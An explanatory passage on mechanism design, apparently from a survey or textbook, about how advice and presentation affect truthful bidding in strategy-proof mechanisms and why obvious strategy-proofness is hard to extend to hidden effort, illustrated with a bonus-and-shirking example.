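Advice has not been enough to make everyone report truthfully. The Israeli match gave applicants a lecture for a general audience showing that its mechanism was strategy-proof, and some still ranked the unfunded place first. The lecture may have had some effect, because nobody knows what the same applicants would have done without it.

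Li notes that few laboratory experiments have tested advice, perhaps because subjects may follow it just to please the experimenter. He names a 2022 experiment by Masuda and colleagues as a rare exception. Yves Breitmoser and Sebastian Schweighofer-Kodritsch found in 2022 that subjects also bid truthfully more often in a second-price auction when its presentation made its link to an ascending auction clear. Part of the ascending auction's advantage may therefore come from what bidders see, not from the chance to decide step by step. In Li's experiment, bidders in the ascending auction could also see how many rivals were left.

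Yannai Gonczarowski and colleagues study which descriptions help people see that a mechanism is strategy-proof. For example, a seller could describe the second-price auction to Ana as a price menu, in which the other bids set a price and she gets the painting at that price if her bid is higher.

### No evidence yet on hidden actions

None of these studies also tests hidden actions. The laboratory auctions end once the winner collects the money. Medical graduates later choose how hard to work, but the studies measure only their lists. Li assumes that nothing happens after the mechanism ends, and notes that later moves often leave agents without a dominant strategy.

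His definition is also hard to extend to hidden effort. Suppose the bonus for success in the earlier job scheme is 5.50. A skilled person who works always succeeds and earns 5.50 − 2 = 3.50. One who shirks earns 2.75 on average, but 5.50 with luck. Working is not obviously dominant, because the best result of shirking beats the certain result of working. The same is true whenever a shirker can, with luck, produce a result that a worker might also produce, because the shirker then gets the same pay without the effort. A bigger bonus doesn't help, since the lucky shirker gets it too.
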